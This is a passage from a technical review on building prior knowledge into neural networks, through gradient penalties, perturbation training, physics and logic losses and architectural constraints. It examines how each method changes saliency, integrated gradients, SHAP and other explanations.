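| Gradient penalty | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 0.61 | 0.89 |

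The gradient penalty may have performed poorly partly because of the set-up. The penalty needed so much memory that the researchers had to use small batches and a low learning rate, and they could not search widely for better settings.

Contextual decomposition can also express knowledge that a mask cannot. In one experiment, each digit had its own colour in the training images, and the test images reversed the colours. Colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so no mask can separate them. Rieger and colleagues penalised the contributions of single pixels, which carry colour but not shape, and test accuracy rose from 0.2% to 31.0%. Accuracy stayed at 0.2% with the gradient penalty and reached 10.0%, the level of random guessing, with expected gradients.

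Rieger's team also reported that their method trained faster than expected gradients, the method of Erion and colleagues. Erion and colleagues attribute this result to errors in how Rieger's team reimplemented expected gradients, and say that expected gradients is often faster.

Other researchers penalise explanations of higher-level features. Díaz-Rodríguez, Lamas and colleagues (2021), in *EXplainable Neural-Symbolic Learning (X-NeSyL) methodology to fuse deep learning representations*, classify the architectural style of monuments from parts such as arches, using a graph that links parts to styles. They penalise Shapley values that contradict the graph. Their full method, which also includes a new network architecture, reduced the distance between the network's explanations and the graph from 0.93 to as little as 0.55.

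Recent work extends the approach to time series. *PhysAttNet* (Saadallah, Tjus and colleagues, 2026) forecasts cutting forces in milling machines and gamma-ray flares from distant galaxies. In both, the important events are smooth peaks. The network's attention head assigns a weight to each past moment, and the loss penalises weights that are scattered, jagged or far from the peaks. This penalty improved the forecasts without annotated examples, but because it acts on attention weights, it does not determine the input gradient. Saadallah and colleagues also describe RioT, a 2025 method that constrains the attributions themselves, either over time or by frequency.

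### Effects on explanations that training did not penalise

If a penalty changes only the explanation it targets, the network may still be using the shortcut. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, tested for this by training networks in several ways and explaining each one with input gradients, Grad-CAM and LIME. Grad-CAM makes a coarse heatmap from the gradients at a late layer of an image network. LIME hides parts of the image and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions.

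For each explanation, they kept the positive attributions, rescaled them to between 0 and 1, and calculated the percentage of the shortcut's pixels whose attribution was above a threshold. The table shows these percentages (lower is better) and the test accuracy for Decoy MNIST.

| Training | Input gradients | Grad-CAM | LIME | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | 23.1 | 38.7 | 59.8 | 78.9 |
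| Penalty on input gradients | 0.0 | 13.3 | 32.1 | 98.8 |
| Penalty on Grad-CAM | 11.9 | 1.5 | 33.3 | 97.4 |
| Penalty on contextual decomposition | 15.0 | 27.8 | 37.9 | 97.1 |
| Reward for Grad-CAM on the digit | 11.9 | 46.8 | 53.8 | 96.6 |
| Extra images with randomised squares | 7.3 | 14.7 | 36.9 | 98.9 |

Each penalty on input gradients or Grad-CAM lowered the score for the explanation it targeted the most, but it also lowered the other two scores. Adding training images with randomised squares lowered all three scores without penalising any explanation, so prior knowledge introduced through the training data can also change the input gradient.

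With the gradient penalty, the network was as accurate as one trained without any squares (98.8%), yet LIME still highlighted 32.1% of the square's pixels. Some of that highlighting may be error in LIME rather than a sign that the network uses the square.

On skin photographs, the effects carried over less consistently to other explanation methods. The gradient penalty halved the input-gradient score from 33.2 to 16.6, but lowered the LIME score only from 63.6 to 58.9. The penalty on contextual decomposition cut the Grad-CAM score from 35.2 to 5.4, but the LIME score rose to 67.4.

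Friedrich and colleagues also tried masks that marked a small rectangle covering neither the digit nor the square. These masks contain no useful knowledge, so they should not help. With the gradient penalty, they raised accuracy on Decoy MNIST by 3.3 percentage points, compared with 19.9 for the correct masks. With the penalty on contextual decomposition, they raised it by 17.8 points, compared with 18.2 for the correct masks, so most of that penalty's benefit in this test did not depend on the knowledge in the mask.

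Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, found a clearer carry-over on chest X-rays. They tested GradMask, which penalises the sensitivity of the difference between two class scores to pixels outside a chosen region. In a task about enlarged hearts, they measured how well the most important pixels overlapped with that region, where 1 is a perfect match. The overlap rose from 0.40 to 0.57 for input gradients, from 0.33 to 0.50 for integrated gradients, and from 0.41 to 0.50 for occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records how the scores change. Because occlusion does not use gradients, its increase is good evidence that the network itself had changed.

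Gradient-based explanations can also improve together without a mask. In *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021) replace the features with the smallest gradients by random values during training and penalise any resulting change in the predictions. This injects only the assumption that many features are irrelevant. To test the explanations, they took images of digits and removed the pixels that each method rated most important. With every gradient-based method they tried, accuracy fell faster than it did for an ordinary network, which suggests that the explanations were better at identifying important pixels.

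### Flat at the training examples, steep between them

A network can satisfy a gradient penalty at every training example and still rely on the marked feature. Suppose a square in each image is black in one class and white in the other, and let $s$ be its brightness, from 0 to 1. The analysts mark it as irrelevant, but the network computes

$$f(s)=3s^2-2s^3$$

The slope is $6s(1-s)$, which is zero for both black and white squares. The penalty is therefore zero, even though changing the square from black to white raises the output from 0 to 1.

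Saliency and gradient times input are also zero for every training image, and so is the slope of a differential ALE curve. The standard ALE estimate, with a single bin from 0 to 1, rises by 1. Integrated gradients from a black square to a white one also gives 1, and expected gradients assigns 0.5 to a white square if the two colours are equally common. Whether researchers find the shortcut therefore depends on which explanation they use.

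Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, argue that this is a general weakness of gradient penalties. A zero slope at the training examples limits how much the output changes elsewhere only if the function cannot bend quickly between them. They prove a version of this for Gaussian processes, a type of model with an explicit setting for smoothness. Even when the slope is zero at every training point, the effect of changing an irrelevant feature is negligible only if the function is very smooth.

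For a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, the paper derives a similar result in which the change grows with the distance moved and the sum of the squared weights. The derivation establishes only an upper limit on this growth, although the formula presents it as the actual rate. If the network ignores the feature, the change is zero, however large the other weights are.

Strong weight decay reduces the problem by making the network smoother, but it also makes the network less sensitive to features that should matter. In a small test with two features, one of them irrelevant, the gradient penalty alone produced a decision boundary that was correct around each training point but curved in between, and adding strong weight decay straightened it.

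Heo and colleagues propose changing the marked features during training and requiring the prediction to stay correct. With $\ell$ as the ordinary loss on one example, training minimises

$$\sum_n\Big[\ell\big(f(x_n),y_n\big)+\alpha\max_{|\epsilon_d|\le\kappa}\ell\big(f(x_n+\epsilon\odot A_n),y_n\big)\Big]$$

The mask $A_n$ restricts the changes $\epsilon$ to the marked features, and $\kappa$ limits their size. In the example with the square, a change of up to 1 would expose the shortcut. Finding the worst change exactly is usually too difficult, so the researchers either search for it in a few steps or calculate bounds that cover every permitted change. A simpler version adds random noise to the marked features.

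Ross and colleagues had considered perturbations and preferred gradients, because users would otherwise have to decide how to vary each type of feature. Perturbations also work poorly when there are many irrelevant features. Heo and colleagues show this for a linear model in which $D$ irrelevant features each equal the outcome and one relevant feature equals the outcome plus noise of variance $1/K$. Training with random noise of variance 1 on the irrelevant features gives them a combined weight of

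$$\frac{D}{D+K}$$

With $K=10$, this is 0.5 for 10 irrelevant features and 0.99 for 1,000. The noise is independent for each feature, so it largely cancels out when the model averages many features.

Gradient penalties and perturbations therefore have different weaknesses, and combining them can work much better than either alone. Heo and colleagues tested this on a harder version of Decoy MNIST, where half of each image contains a digit and the other half a colour that reveals the label. In the test images, the colour belongs to a different digit.

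| Training | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst digit |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | 15.1% | 10.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 72.5% | 46.2% |
| Perturbations with bounds | 68.1% | 47.6% |
| Both | 96.9% | 95.0% |

The median gradient size on the coloured half was 0.0023 with the gradient penalty and 6.7 with perturbations. Relative to the gradient on the digit, however, it was 0.26 with the gradient penalty and only 0.05 with perturbations, because the gradient penalty had also flattened the response to the digit. A saliency map normally rescales the gradients so that the largest is 1, so the gradient-penalised network would appear to rely more on the colour, although its gradient there was thousands of times smaller.

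The combination also helped on real photographs. One task was to recognise diseased leaves after the researchers replaced the background with a uniform colour. Accuracy on the worse of the two classes was 54.8% for the uninformed network, 68.2% with the gradient penalty, 73.8% with bounded perturbations and 80.1% with both.

### Better explanations without better predictions

Researchers often treat a saliency map that highlights sensible features as evidence that a network will work on new data. Viviano and colleagues tested this assumption on X-rays by changing the link between the disease and an irrelevant property of the images. In the enlarged-heart task, 90% of the healthy patients in the training data came from one hospital dataset and 90% of the sick patients from another, and the test data reversed this. The preferred region was a circle that excluded the edges of the image. In the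 pneumonia task, the irrelevant property was the direction from which the X-ray was taken, and the preferred regions were boxes around the signs of disease.

The table gives averages over ten training runs. Overlap again compares the most important pixels, according to input gradients, with the preferred region.

| Training | Heart: AUROC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUROC | Pneumonia: overlap |
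|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Ross's gradient penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Shuffled pixels outside the region | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Activation penalty | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |

The activation penalty makes the network's internal response to an image similar to its response when the pixels outside the region are shuffled. It gave the best pneumonia predictions but slightly reduced the overlap. GradMask gave the best overlap in that task, but its predictions were no better than guessing. When the heart data contained no link between hospital and disease, GradMask still raised the overlap from 0.48 to 0.55, but the AUROC only rose from 0.93 to 0.94. Viviano and colleagues concluded that saliency maps may not be a valid way to check whether a network has learned a shortcut.

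Ross's penalty barely changed the explanations in either task, so we can learn little from its results about whether better explanations lead to better predictions. The penalty may have had little effect partly because of the factor $(1-2p_1)$, which weakens it when predictions are uncertain. GradMask acts directly on the difference between the class scores and has no such factor. Poor tuning could also be responsible, since the researchers found some methods much harder to tune than others.

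The overlap also measures only where the important pixels are, and a real sign of disease and a shortcut can be in the same place. For example, a hospital's equipment may affect the brightness or texture of the whole X-ray, including the lungs. When Viviano and colleagues used artificial images with a shortcut in a known corner, networks with better overlap did make better predictions. They caution that their medical datasets were small and that the differences between training and test data were unusually large.

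Friedrich's skin cancer results show a similar mismatch. The gradient penalty reduced attribution to the coloured patches but did not improve accuracy on test images without patches, which was 88.1%, compared with 88.4% for the uninformed network. The penalised network may have relied on another shortcut that nobody had marked, since its Grad-CAM maps highlighted the dark corners found in some photographs.

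## Training with equations and logical rules

Scientists and doctors often have knowledge that isn't about the importance of any one feature, such as the equation for how a substance decays or a written protocol for diagnosing diabetes. Engineers can turn either into a term in the training loss. The term for the equation usually contains the input gradient, but the term for the protocol involves only the network's output, so the two affect explanations differently.

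### When the equation contains the gradient

A physics-informed neural network typically takes a time and a position as inputs and predicts a physical quantity, such as temperature, at that point. *VERaiPHY* (2026) gives the usual loss as $L_{\text{data}}+\lambda L_{\text{phys}}$, where the second term measures how far the network's output is from satisfying the governing equation. To compute this term, training differentiates the output with respect to time and position, which gives the same derivatives that saliency displays.

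Take a quantity $u$ that starts at 1 and decays according to $u'=-2u$. The network's only input is the time $t$, and training minimises

$$\big(u(0)-1\big)^2+\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(u'(t_j)+2u(t_j)\big)^2$$

The engineers choose the times $t_j$ and need no measurements at them. Only $u=e^{-2t}$ satisfies both conditions at every time. For comparison, suppose an uninformed network is trained on only two exact measurements, at $t=0$ and $t=1$, and joins them with a straight line. The table gives the explanations for both networks at $t=0.5$.

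| | Uninformed network | Informed network |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 0.568 | 0.368 |
| Derivative | −0.865 | −0.736 |
| Gradient times input | −0.432 | −0.368 |
| Integrated gradients from $t=0$ | −0.432 | −0.632 |

The injected knowledge determines every number in the right-hand column. Injecting it makes time look less important according to gradient times input but more important according to integrated gradients, because the true curve falls steeply at first and has flattened by $t=0.5$. Gradient times input also depends on where time zero is set. If the decay began at $t=10$, the derivative half a unit later would still be −0.736, but gradient times input would be −7.73.

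Unlike an architecture with the law built in, a penalty permits small violations, but a small violation means a small error in the slope. Let $r=u'+2u$ be the network's violation of the equation and $e$ its prediction error. The error in the slope is then $r-2e$. If $|r|$ never exceeds 0.01 and the starting value is exact, the slope at $t=0.5$ is wrong by at most 0.016, or about 2%.

Accurate predictions alone do not guarantee this. Adding the ripple from the earlier credit example, $0.001\sin(1000t)$, to the exact solution changes the predictions by at most 0.001, but it changes the slope at $t=0.5$ from −0.74 to −1.62. It also raises the mean squared violation of the equation from 0 to about 0.5, so training with the physics term would remove the ripple, even though it could easily be too small to notice in measurements.

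### When the equation leaves the gradient free

Without the starting value, the equation $u'=-2u$ fixes only the ratio of the slope to the prediction. Any multiple of $e^{-2t}$ satisfies it, including the zero function, whose explanations are all zero.

The convection equation $u_t+30u_x=0$, which describes a flow carrying a pattern along unchanged, has the same weakness. It requires the time derivative to be exactly −30 times the position derivative, but it does not set the size of either. In *PhysSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) trained three networks on this equation and gave the starting and boundary conditions 100 times the weight of the equation. The networks still failed, with an average relative error of 0.98. A network that output zero everywhere would satisfy the equation perfectly and have a relative error of 1. At a speed of 1 instead of 30, the error was 0.03.

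Engineers may care more about a physical parameter, such as the decay rate $k$ in $u_t=-ku$, than about time. They can make $k$ a second input, but the equation doesn't contain the derivative with respect to $k$. If the training points cover a range of rates, the solution is $e^{-kt}$ for all of them, and its derivative with respect to $k$ is −0.184 at $t=0.5$ and $k=2$. If every training point has $k=2$, this derivative can take any value.

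Some laws relate only a network's outputs to each other. Suppose a network predicts what share $a$ of a raw material reacts at temperature $x$ and what share $b$ is left over, so that $a+b=1$. The functions $a=0.5+wx$ and $b=0.5-wx$ satisfy this law for every $w$. The slopes must be opposite, but only the data can determine their size and which one is positive.

Limits on a single output constrain the slopes even less. Kapusuzoglu and Mahadevan (2026) predicted the porosity of 3D-printed plastic from the nozzle's temperature and speed in *Information fusion and machine learning for sensitivity analysis using physics knowledge*, first published in 2021. They penalised predictions that were negative or above the part's initial porosity. They then computed each feature's first-order Sobol' index, the share of the variance in the predictions that the feature explains on its own. The table gives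 the 95% ranges for temperature's index.

| Parts in the training data | Uninformed network | Informed network |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45–0.50 | 0.52–0.59 |
| 10 | 0.22–0.23 | 0.18–0.19 |
| 20 | 0.17–0.18 | 0.15–0.17 |
| 30 | 0.23–0.25 | 0.17–0.18 |
| 39 | 0.30–0.32 | 0.22–0.24 |

Sobol' indices are computed from predictions alone, but if an input's index differs between two networks, their gradients must also differ somewhere. With 30 parts, the networks had the same average error, but temperature had a lower index in the informed network.

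The physics term may not have caused these differences. The uninformed network's index rose from 0.17–0.18 to 0.30–0.32 as the training set grew from 20 to 39 parts. The ranges come from randomly switching off units in a trained network, so they do not include the variation between training runs. Kapusuzoglu and Mahadevan do not report how often the uninformed network predicted an impossible porosity, and if it never did, the penalty had nothing to correct. In their second example, on lake temperatures, the physics term lowered the index for the day of the year with 750 measurements and raised it with 1,000.

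### Solving an equation without representing it

Saliency depends only on the function a network computes, so two networks with the same output everywhere have the same input gradient, even if their hidden layers work differently. A correct saliency map therefore doesn't show that a network represents the physical mechanism internally, and recent studies have reached conflicting conclusions about whether physics-informed networks do.

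Patkhedkar, Lakhani and colleagues (2026), in *A Graph-Based Inspection and Intervention Tool for Assessing Mechanistic Learning in PINNs*, examined one network trained on Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow:

$$u_t+uu_x=\nu u_{xx}$$

The researchers slightly enlarged the weights of one layer at a time and recorded which layer most influenced each of seven quantities, such as the viscosity $\nu$ and the diffusion term $\nu u_{xx}$. The network satisfied the equation closely, with a mean squared violation of 0.0002. But enlarging the weights of the layer most associated with viscosity usually changed the solution in the opposite direction from a real increase in viscosity. In the later part of the training period, the most influential layer was different for five of the seven quantities, although the violation there was even smaller.

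The evidence for these shifts is weak. In 100 repetitions, the layer that won most often for the slope $u_x$ had 23 wins over the whole period, and a different layer led in the later part with 22. An even split among the seven hidden layers would give each about 14 wins. Repeating the test on independently trained networks would show whether the shifts are real.

Patil and colleagues found more structure in 36 networks trained on 12 equations. They tested whether a linear formula could recover each term of an equation from the last hidden layer, using reference solutions calculated separately from the network. For comparison, they ran the same test on untrained networks and on networks trained on other equations. They wrote down their predictions before training networks on the last three equations. The table shows how well the formula recovered the diffusion term in each of these three,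 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

| Equation | Trained network | 95% of comparison networks were below |
|---|---|---|
| Burgers, starting from a smooth bump | 0.991 | 0.149 |
| Modified Burgers | 0.988 | 0.616 |
| Advection–diffusion | 0.998 | 0.224 |

A formula using only time, position and the network's prediction recovered 0.36 to 0.70 of the diffusion terms, so the hidden layer seems to contain information that the output lacks. The same formula already recovered 0.81 to 0.96 of the advection terms, which describe transport by the flow.

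Networks that solved their equations poorly generally encoded less of this structure, but the failed convection networks still beat the comparison networks on three of the four quantities tested with the linear formula.

For someone using saliency, the accuracy of the solution matters more than either result. The network that Patkhedkar and colleagues studied had an error of 4% within its training period, from $t=0$ to $t=1$, but 32% between $t=1$ and $t=2$, where training had not enforced the equation, so its slopes there may be wrong.

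### Data that already obey a law

If the training data follow a law exactly, a network might learn the right slopes without any constraint. Pati and Mallikarjunaiah (2025), in *Neural Networks as Physics-Consistent Surrogates*, tested this on rubber-like materials. They generated stresses $\sigma$ from the Mooney–Rivlin law, which they print as

$$\sigma=2\Big(C_1+\frac{C_2}{\lambda}\Big)\big(\lambda-\lambda^{-2}\big)$$

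where $\lambda$ is the length of the stretched material relative to its original length, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ describe the material. They trained the network on squared error alone. The method that they call physics-aware distillation comes after training and leaves the network unchanged. It fits the law to the predictions in order to recover the two constants.

Pati and Mallikarjunaiah report a correlation of 0.97 between the network's attributions and the slope of the law, and conclude that the network learned the material's stiffness. That correlation is hard to reconcile with the law as printed. With the constants they recovered, 0.329 and 0.0923, the slope falls from 2.53 for unstretched material to 1.06 at a stretch of 1.6. But they describe attributions that rise steadily with the stretch, which would make the correlation negative.

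The printed law may be missing a factor of $\lambda$, since the standard formula for the type of stress named in the paper has $\lambda^2-\lambda^{-1}$ in the last bracket. With that factor, the slope would stay between 2.43 and 2.64, which does not match a steady rise either. Integrated gradients should still rise, because unstretched material has no stress and so, by completeness, the attribution equals the stress itself.

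The expectation behind the study is still reasonable for a network with one input and dense, noise-free data. If the predictions at two stretches 0.1 apart are each within 0.002 of the truth, the average slope between them is within 0.04 of the true average slope. With several inputs, the data may constrain the slopes less. The Lorenz-63 network described earlier, for example, forecast very accurately but had inaccurate slopes. Pati and Mallikarjunaiah did not train a constrained network for comparison, so their study can't show whether a physics term would have changed the attributions.

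### Logical rules can flatten the gradient

A clinical rule such as "glucose of at least 126 and a body mass index of at least 30 means diabetes" constrains the network's answer for certain patients. A simple rule loss adds $-\log p$ for each patient who meets both conditions, where $p$ is the predicted probability of diabetes. Other rules require yes-or-no answers. In *Injecting Logical Constraints into Neural Networks via Straight-Through Estimators*, Yang, Lee and Park (2023) round the network's outputs to 0 or 1 before checking the rule. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which would stop training. They therefore use an estimator that passes the parameter gradient through the rounding step.

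Neither loss contains the input gradient. A rule loss changes the slopes only as a side effect of changing the outputs. Pushing a probability towards 1 tends to reduce its slope because, with a single score for diabetes, the slope of the probability is $p(1-p)$ times the slope of the score, as in the earlier formula for two classes.

Let $x$ be glucose above the threshold, rescaled so that a score of $2x$ gives one patient a probability of 0.90. Training can raise that probability to 0.99 by adding a constant to the score or by increasing the coefficient of $x$. The table shows both cases, with integrated gradients computed for the probability using the threshold as the baseline.

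| | Before | Constant added | Steeper score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of diabetes | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Slope of the score | 2 | 2 | 4.18 |
| Slope of the probability | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.49 |

In the last column, glucose affects the score twice as strongly as before, but its saliency for the probability is less than a quarter of what it was. Integrated gradients and saliency for the score both show the increase.

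The factor $p(1-p)$ is the same for all of a patient's features, so it does not change their ranking for that patient. It does affect comparisons between two networks and averages of saliency over many patients. Borderline patients dominate such an average, and the patients whom the rule covers most clearly contribute least to it.

If a network reproduced the rule exactly, its output would be flat on both sides of 126 and jump between them. For a patient with a body mass index of 35 and a glucose level of 160, saliency would be zero for both the probability and the score, although glucose decided the diagnosis. The standard ALE estimate would show the jump because it compares predictions at the edges of each bin. Differential ALE would miss it unless a patient's glucose fell on the steep part.

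A network can also satisfy a rule in an unintended way. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that is given three images of handwritten digits and is trained only on the rule that the first two digits must add up to the third. It can label every image 0, since 0 + 0 = 0. If it does so by ignoring the images, its input gradient is zero for every pixel. In another of the paper's examples, a driving system must stop for red lights and pedestrians, and learns to represent pedestrians as red lights. Its decisions are correct, but a saliency map for "red light" could highlight a pedestrian.

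### A diabetes network with and without a protocol

The surrogate-rule comparison mentioned at the start comes from Sirocchi and colleagues, in *Evaluating Machine Learning Models against Clinical Protocols for Enhanced Interpretability*. They used the records of 768 Pima women, with eight features per record, and a protocol with two rules. One is the rule above, and the other classifies a patient as healthy if her body mass index is at most 25 and her glucose is at most 100.

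Their loss multiplies the ordinary loss by $1+\alpha$ for every patient whom the protocol diagnoses correctly. With $\alpha=1.5$, the value used for the explanations, these patients count 2.5 times as much as the others. The loss does not penalise breaking the rules, and if a rule contradicts a patient's recorded outcome, training still uses the outcome with its normal weight.

Sirocchi and colleagues trained each kind of network 100 times, on different splits of the data:

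| | Data only | With the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.762 | 0.765 |
| Share of diabetes cases found | 0.599 | 0.689 |
| Share of diabetes diagnoses that were correct | 0.684 | 0.657 |
| Accuracy on patients the protocol gets right | 0.903 | 0.965 |

The informed networks made fewer new mistakes on patients the protocol already handles well, partly because they diagnosed diabetes about a fifth more often.

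The explanations were rules that a decision-tree algorithm extracted from each network, not gradients. To compare them with the protocol, the researchers cut each feature's range at every threshold in any of the rules and marked each interval 1 if it satisfied a rule and 0 if it did not. Suppose the cuts for glucose are at 100, 126 and 140. The protocol's condition, at least 126, becomes (0, 0, 1, 1), and a network's condition of at least 140 becomes (0, 0, 0, 1). The four similarity measures give:

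- **XNOR**, the share of positions that agree: 3/4.
- **Jaccard**, the shared 1s divided by the positions where either has a 1: 1/2.
- **Dice**, twice the shared 1s divided by the total number of 1s: 2/3.
- **Cosine**, the cosine of the angle between the two lists: 0.71.

For each patient the protocol covered, the researchers compared the protocol's rule with the one extracted from the network, then averaged the results. The informed networks' rules were closer to the protocol even for patients every model diagnosed correctly, so the difference did not come only from better predictions. When the researchers extracted more than five rules per network, the informed networks' rules also varied less between training runs.

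The extra weight pushes the predictions for typical patients towards 0 or 1. This could lower the saliency of glucose and body mass index for the predicted probability, even as the extracted rules move closer to a protocol based on those two features.

### Few direct comparisons

Few studies appear to compute gradient-based explanations with and without a physics or logic loss. Garouani, Mothe and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test for injected rules in *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*. They trained networks with and without injected rules on census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and explained them with SHAP, a method based on Shapley values. Features that appear in the rules, such as capital gains and education, had more influence in the networks with injected rules, while importance was spread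 over more features in the others.

Garouani and colleagues show this only in a plot for one network of each kind. They also injected the rules into the network's first layer instead of the loss. The rules came from a decision tree trained on the same data, so the experiment tests whether a network follows injected rules but adds no outside knowledge. Deliberately wrong rules lowered accuracy from 85.5% to 84.1%, but the plot omits the network trained with them, so it's unclear whether they shifted the explanations as much.

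## Building knowledge into the network's structure

A network trained with a penalty can still break a rule where the data outweigh the penalty or where training never evaluates the penalty. Designers can instead choose a structure that satisfies the rule for any weights. Some properties of the input gradient, and the matching properties of the explanations, then hold before training begins.

### Removing an input

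To build in the knowledge that a feature is irrelevant, designers can withhold it from the network. A mask does this by multiplying each input by a fixed number $m_i$, either 1 or 0, before it reaches the rest of the network $g$:

$$f(x)=g(m_1x_1,\dots,m_dx_d),\qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}=m_i\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_i}$$

where $z_i=m_ix_i$. If $m_i=0$, the derivative is exactly zero at every input, including inputs unlike any in the training data. Saliency, gradient times input and integrated gradients are then zero for that feature, and its ALE curve is flat. A penalty gives a weaker result. In the earlier credit example, a penalty combined with weight decay always left some weight on advertising, and a gradient penalty at black and white squares allowed a steep slope between them.

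Removing a feature shifts its effect to other features, as it shifted advertising's effect to profit in the credit example. If the analysts were wrong and advertising was the real cause, the network would fit the data just as well, and every explanation would attribute the effect to profit.

This kind of mask is also the same for every example. The coloured patches in the skin photographs appear in different places, so designers cannot exclude them by removing one fixed set of pixels. Ross's penalty can handle the patches because it allows a separate mask for each photograph.

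### Fixing the sign of a slope

Suppose the bank's network has one hidden layer:

$$f(x)=\sum_k v_k\,\phi\Big(\sum_i w_{ki}x_i+b_k\Big),\qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}=\sum_k v_k\,\phi'(\cdot)\,w_{k1}$$

where $x_1$ is profit and $\phi$ never falls, so $\phi'$ is never negative. If every $v_k$ is at least 0 and every $w_{k1}$ is at most 0, each term of the derivative is zero or negative, and predicted risk cannot rise with profit for any firm. Designers can enforce this by writing $v_k=a_k^2$ and $w_{k1}=-u_k^2$ and letting training adjust $a_k$ and $u_k$. In a deeper network, all the weights after the first layer must be non-negative. The first-layer weights on other features stay free.

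The ALE curve for profit then cannot slope the wrong way, and nobody has to check sampled points, as they do with monotonicity penalties.

However, the same design can constrain more than the sign of the slope. A ReLU network whose later weights are all non-negative is convex, so its slope for a feature never decreases as that feature rises. If engineers used this design to make concrete's predicted strength rise with age, the partial dependence curve could be straight or bend upwards, but it could never level off like the true curve. An S-shaped activation function avoids this problem because its slope can fall as well as rise.

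### Gradients that rotate with the input

Some networks give the same output when the input is rotated. If $R$ is a rotation matrix, then $f(Rx)=f(x)$ for every $x$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $x$, and then multiplying by $R$, gives

$$R^{\top}\nabla f(Rx)=\nabla f(x)$$

$$\nabla f(Rx)=R\,\nabla f(x)$$

The second line uses $RR^{\top}=I$, which holds for every rotation, so the gradient at the rotated input is the original gradient rotated in the same way. *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2023) proves this for any symmetry whose matrix satisfies that condition, including reflections and reorderings of the features.

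Other explanations follow the symmetry only under stricter conditions. For example, $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1^2+x_2^2$ depends only on the distance from the origin. At (1, 0), the gradient and gradient times input are both (2, 0). Rotating the input by 45 degrees moves it to (0.71, 0.71). The gradient rotates with it to (1.41, 1.41), as the derivation requires, but gradient times input becomes (1, 1). Crabbé and van der Schaar show that gradient times input and integrated gradients follow the symmetry if it only rearranges the features, as a quarter turn of a square image does. For integrated gradients, the reference input must also stay the same under the symmetry, which is true of a black image but usually not of a randomly chosen photograph.

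The guarantee weakens quickly when the symmetry is only approximate. Let $e(x)=f(Rx)-f(x)$ be the small difference between the two predictions. Then

$$R^{\top}\nabla f(Rx)-\nabla f(x)=\nabla e(x)$$

and $\nabla e$ can be large even when $e$ is tiny, as with the ripple in the earlier examples. Crabbé and van der Schaar observed this in image networks whose design favours rotational symmetry but does not enforce it. The predictions stayed almost unchanged under rotation throughout training, while the gradients stopped rotating with the images.

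They found a similar problem when they injected the symmetry through the training data. They trained networks on randomly shifted heartbeat recordings and pictures of clothing, using an architecture that does not guarantee the same output after a shift. After training, shifting the input barely changed the predictions, but the feature attributions did not reliably move with the signal.

If a network's structure makes it exactly symmetric under rotation, its gradient maps rotate with the image even before training. The symmetry therefore does not show which part of an image matters.

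### Removing inputs from a climate model

*Towards Physically Consistent Deep Learning For Climate Model Parameterizations* (Kühbacher, Iglesias-Suarez and colleagues, 2024) compares attributions for networks given all the inputs with attributions for networks that had some inputs removed. Climate models are too coarse to simulate individual clouds, so researchers train networks to predict how clouds and other small-scale processes heat and moisten the air. In this study, each of the 65 outputs had its own network with up to 94 inputs, mostly temperature, humidity and wind at 30 heights.

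The comparison covered three kinds of network:

- **Standard networks** used all 94 inputs.
- **Causally informed networks** used only the inputs that a causal discovery algorithm had identified as direct causes of the output. The algorithm searches the data, but it relies on causal assumptions and on settings that experts tune with their knowledge of the atmosphere.
- **Masked networks** used inputs selected during training, without a list of known physical causes.

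To find the masks, Kühbacher and colleagues trained each network on all inputs, with a penalty that pushed the first layer's weights towards zero. They scored each input by the size of its remaining weights and removed the inputs that scored below a threshold. They then continued training with each of 20 thresholds and kept the network with the lowest training loss.

They explained the networks with SHAP values. A feature's SHAP value is its Shapley value for a single prediction, which is the average change in the prediction when the feature's actual value becomes known, taken over all orders in which the features could become known. They averaged the absolute SHAP values over 1,000 samples.

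In the standard networks, temperatures high in the atmosphere influenced predicted heating and moistening much lower down. This conflicts with the physics, because convection in the lower atmosphere results mainly from processes there. The standard networks probably learned these links because conditions at different heights are correlated. The links disappeared in both the causally informed and the masked networks, which predicted about as well as the standard ones.

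Part of this result follows from the design. An input that the network never receives has a SHAP value of exactly zero when SHAP fills in unknown features with values from other examples, as it commonly does. Its input gradient is also zero, although the study did not report gradients. The informative findings are that the selection removed the physically implausible inputs and that the predictions did not need them. Many of the remaining inputs also became more influential, especially those at the same height as the output, and the mask alone does not guarantee this increase.

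The masks depended partly on prior knowledge. Kühbacher and colleagues chose the strength of the weight penalty partly by whether the selected inputs made physical sense, so some agreement with physics is unsurprising. They also repeated the selection on a simulation with a sea surface 4 degrees warmer. The selected inputs for moistening shifted upwards at the top of the cloud layer, as expected, because convection reaches higher in a warmer climate. This supports the method, but it means that a mask learned in today's climate could remove inputs that matter in a warmer one.

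### Storm-surge attributions before training

When designers build in a whole physical mechanism, the structure can produce plausible attributions by itself. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Compound Flood Forecasting with Evidence-Graded Explanations*, tested this by explaining untrained copies of their flood-forecasting networks. They used four architectures:

- **Scenario GNN:** a graph neural network, which passes information between connected points in a canal or drainage network, with no built-in physics.
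- **Hybrid:** a neural network with an added branch that calculates water flows.
- **Physics + residual:** a water-balance model with a limited neural correction.
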